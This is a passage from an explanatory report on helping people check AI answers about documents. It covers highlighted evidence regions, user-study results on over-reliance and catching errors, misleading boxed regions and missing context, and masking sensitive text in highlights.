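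The share of wrong answers that people caught, $d$, follows approximately from their published averages. Let $C$ be the share of correct judgements, $A$ the share of answers people accepted and $e = 0.3$ the share of wrong answers. Accepting a right answer adds equally to $C$ and $A$, so only the wrong answers affect the difference:

$$C - A = e\,d - e\,(1-d), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{C-A}{e}\right).$$

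| Support | Seconds per answer | Correct judgements | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% |
| Language model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 41% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the group with written explanations caught significantly fewer errors. The passages reduced checking time by 28% without a significant loss of accuracy. A keyword search picked the passages using the finished answer, so they had no connection with how the AI produced it. This supports Fok and Weld's view that evidence can help people check an answer even if the evidence isn't faithful to the model.

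The passages worked less well for answers that combined information from across the article. For these, accuracy was lower than with the full article, though the difference was not statistically significant. Questions that need several regions of a page could cause the same difficulty.

Fact-checking experiments also support showing people plain evidence. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw search results and a list of evidence were right 79.3% of the time on claims the AI had judged correctly, compared with 61.5% without the AI's help. They did no worse on claims the AI had misjudged, and no other form of assistance achieved both. A company could similarly try showing the clerk the box before the document model's answer.

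People also have to look at the evidence, and a box drawn on the page lets them do so without a click. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people decide whether to use an AI's verdicts on factual claims, with two evidence documents available on the same screen. Of these, 64% opened both documents for every claim, whereas in earlier studies only 10 to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources.

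Adding a written explanation made people less likely to open all the evidence (55 to 57%, compared with 83% without one), but did not significantly change how often they followed the AI. They still followed about 36% of its wrong verdicts. Because everyone had access to the evidence, the experiment can't show how much the evidence itself reduced over-reliance.

Highlighting can also make wrong answers more convincing. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models mark the facts in a question and highlight the same facts in their written solutions. The highlights reduced checking time from 62 to 47 seconds and helped people recognise correct answers, but made them more likely to believe wrong ones. Such highlights show that a solution mentions the right facts, even if it draws the wrong conclusion from them.

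### Plausible regions and missing context

Errors in the maze experiments were easy to see because a wrong path always crossed a wall. A box around the wrong amount on an invoice has no such visible flaw. If the model boxes the subtotal, the clerk sees a clearly printed figure that matches the answer and has to notice that it is labeled as the subtotal.

CoExVQA made this kind of mistake when asked for a name in a letter. It boxed a plausible piece of text and answered "Virginia Slims Superslims Consumer Testi", but the right answer, "PHILIP MORRIS U.S.A.", was at the top of the page. In the user study, participants said the explanation was sufficient in 29% of their judgements of wrong answers, although they accepted only 9% of those answers.

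Running the model again on the region may not expose the problem. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) gives the example of a question about a paper's publication year. One passage leads the model to the correct year but refers to a different paper in the reference list. The model can therefore repeat its answer from a passage that doesn't support it.

For tables, the missing context is often the row and column, so *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends showing reviewers both, along with the value and its place on the page. It also recommends counting the errors that reviewers catch separately from those they accept, since a human reviewer won't necessarily notice a mistake. In one chart error described in *VisProve* (2026), the model's cited regions left out the legend, without which a reader may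 not know what a bar or line represents.

Some answers, even correct ones, can't be checked from one region. If someone asks for the largest expense in a table, a box around "$4,200" shows that the figure is there, but the person must still compare it with every other expense.

Drawing the box on the full page avoids part of this problem, because the restriction applies to the model's reader, and a clerk can still check the column heading or notice a second total further down. In the CoExVQA study, 11 of the 17 participants preferred a rectangle on the visible page, while 5 preferred a dark overlay that hid everything else.

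### Sensitive text in the highlighted region

A system can show the page around an answer only if the user is allowed to see it. *Selective Disclosure*, a 2026 proposal, warns that highlighted regions can expose sensitive information even when the system withholds it from the written answer. Suppose a clerk is allowed to see invoice totals but not bank details. The system can answer a question about the total, but a large highlighted region may include the account number on the next line. Users could also phrase questions so that the model highlights text they are not allowed to read.

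*Selective Disclosure* proposes a system that sets rules for what each user may see, based mainly on their role. The system analyses the page's structure, locates individual lines and masks the restricted ones before showing the explanation. It works with any model, and the paper reports that it greatly reduces leaks while keeping the explanations interpretable.

Cropping an image to the region a question asks about often leaves sensitive details visible that the question doesn't require. *Query-Guided Visual Minimization for Selective Disclosure to Cloud VLMs* (2026) tested cropping on 99 pairs of questions about images with sensitive content. In each pair, only one question required a sensitive item. Cropping kept the item recoverable in 94.1% of the cases that required it, but hid it in only 34.3% of those that didn't. A method that estimated which details each question needed kept the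 item recoverable in 97.1% of the cases that required it and hid it in 71.8% of those that didn't.

Masking can also remove what a person needs to check the answer. If the account number is on the same line as the words "Total due", hiding the whole line leaves the clerk with a figure and no label.
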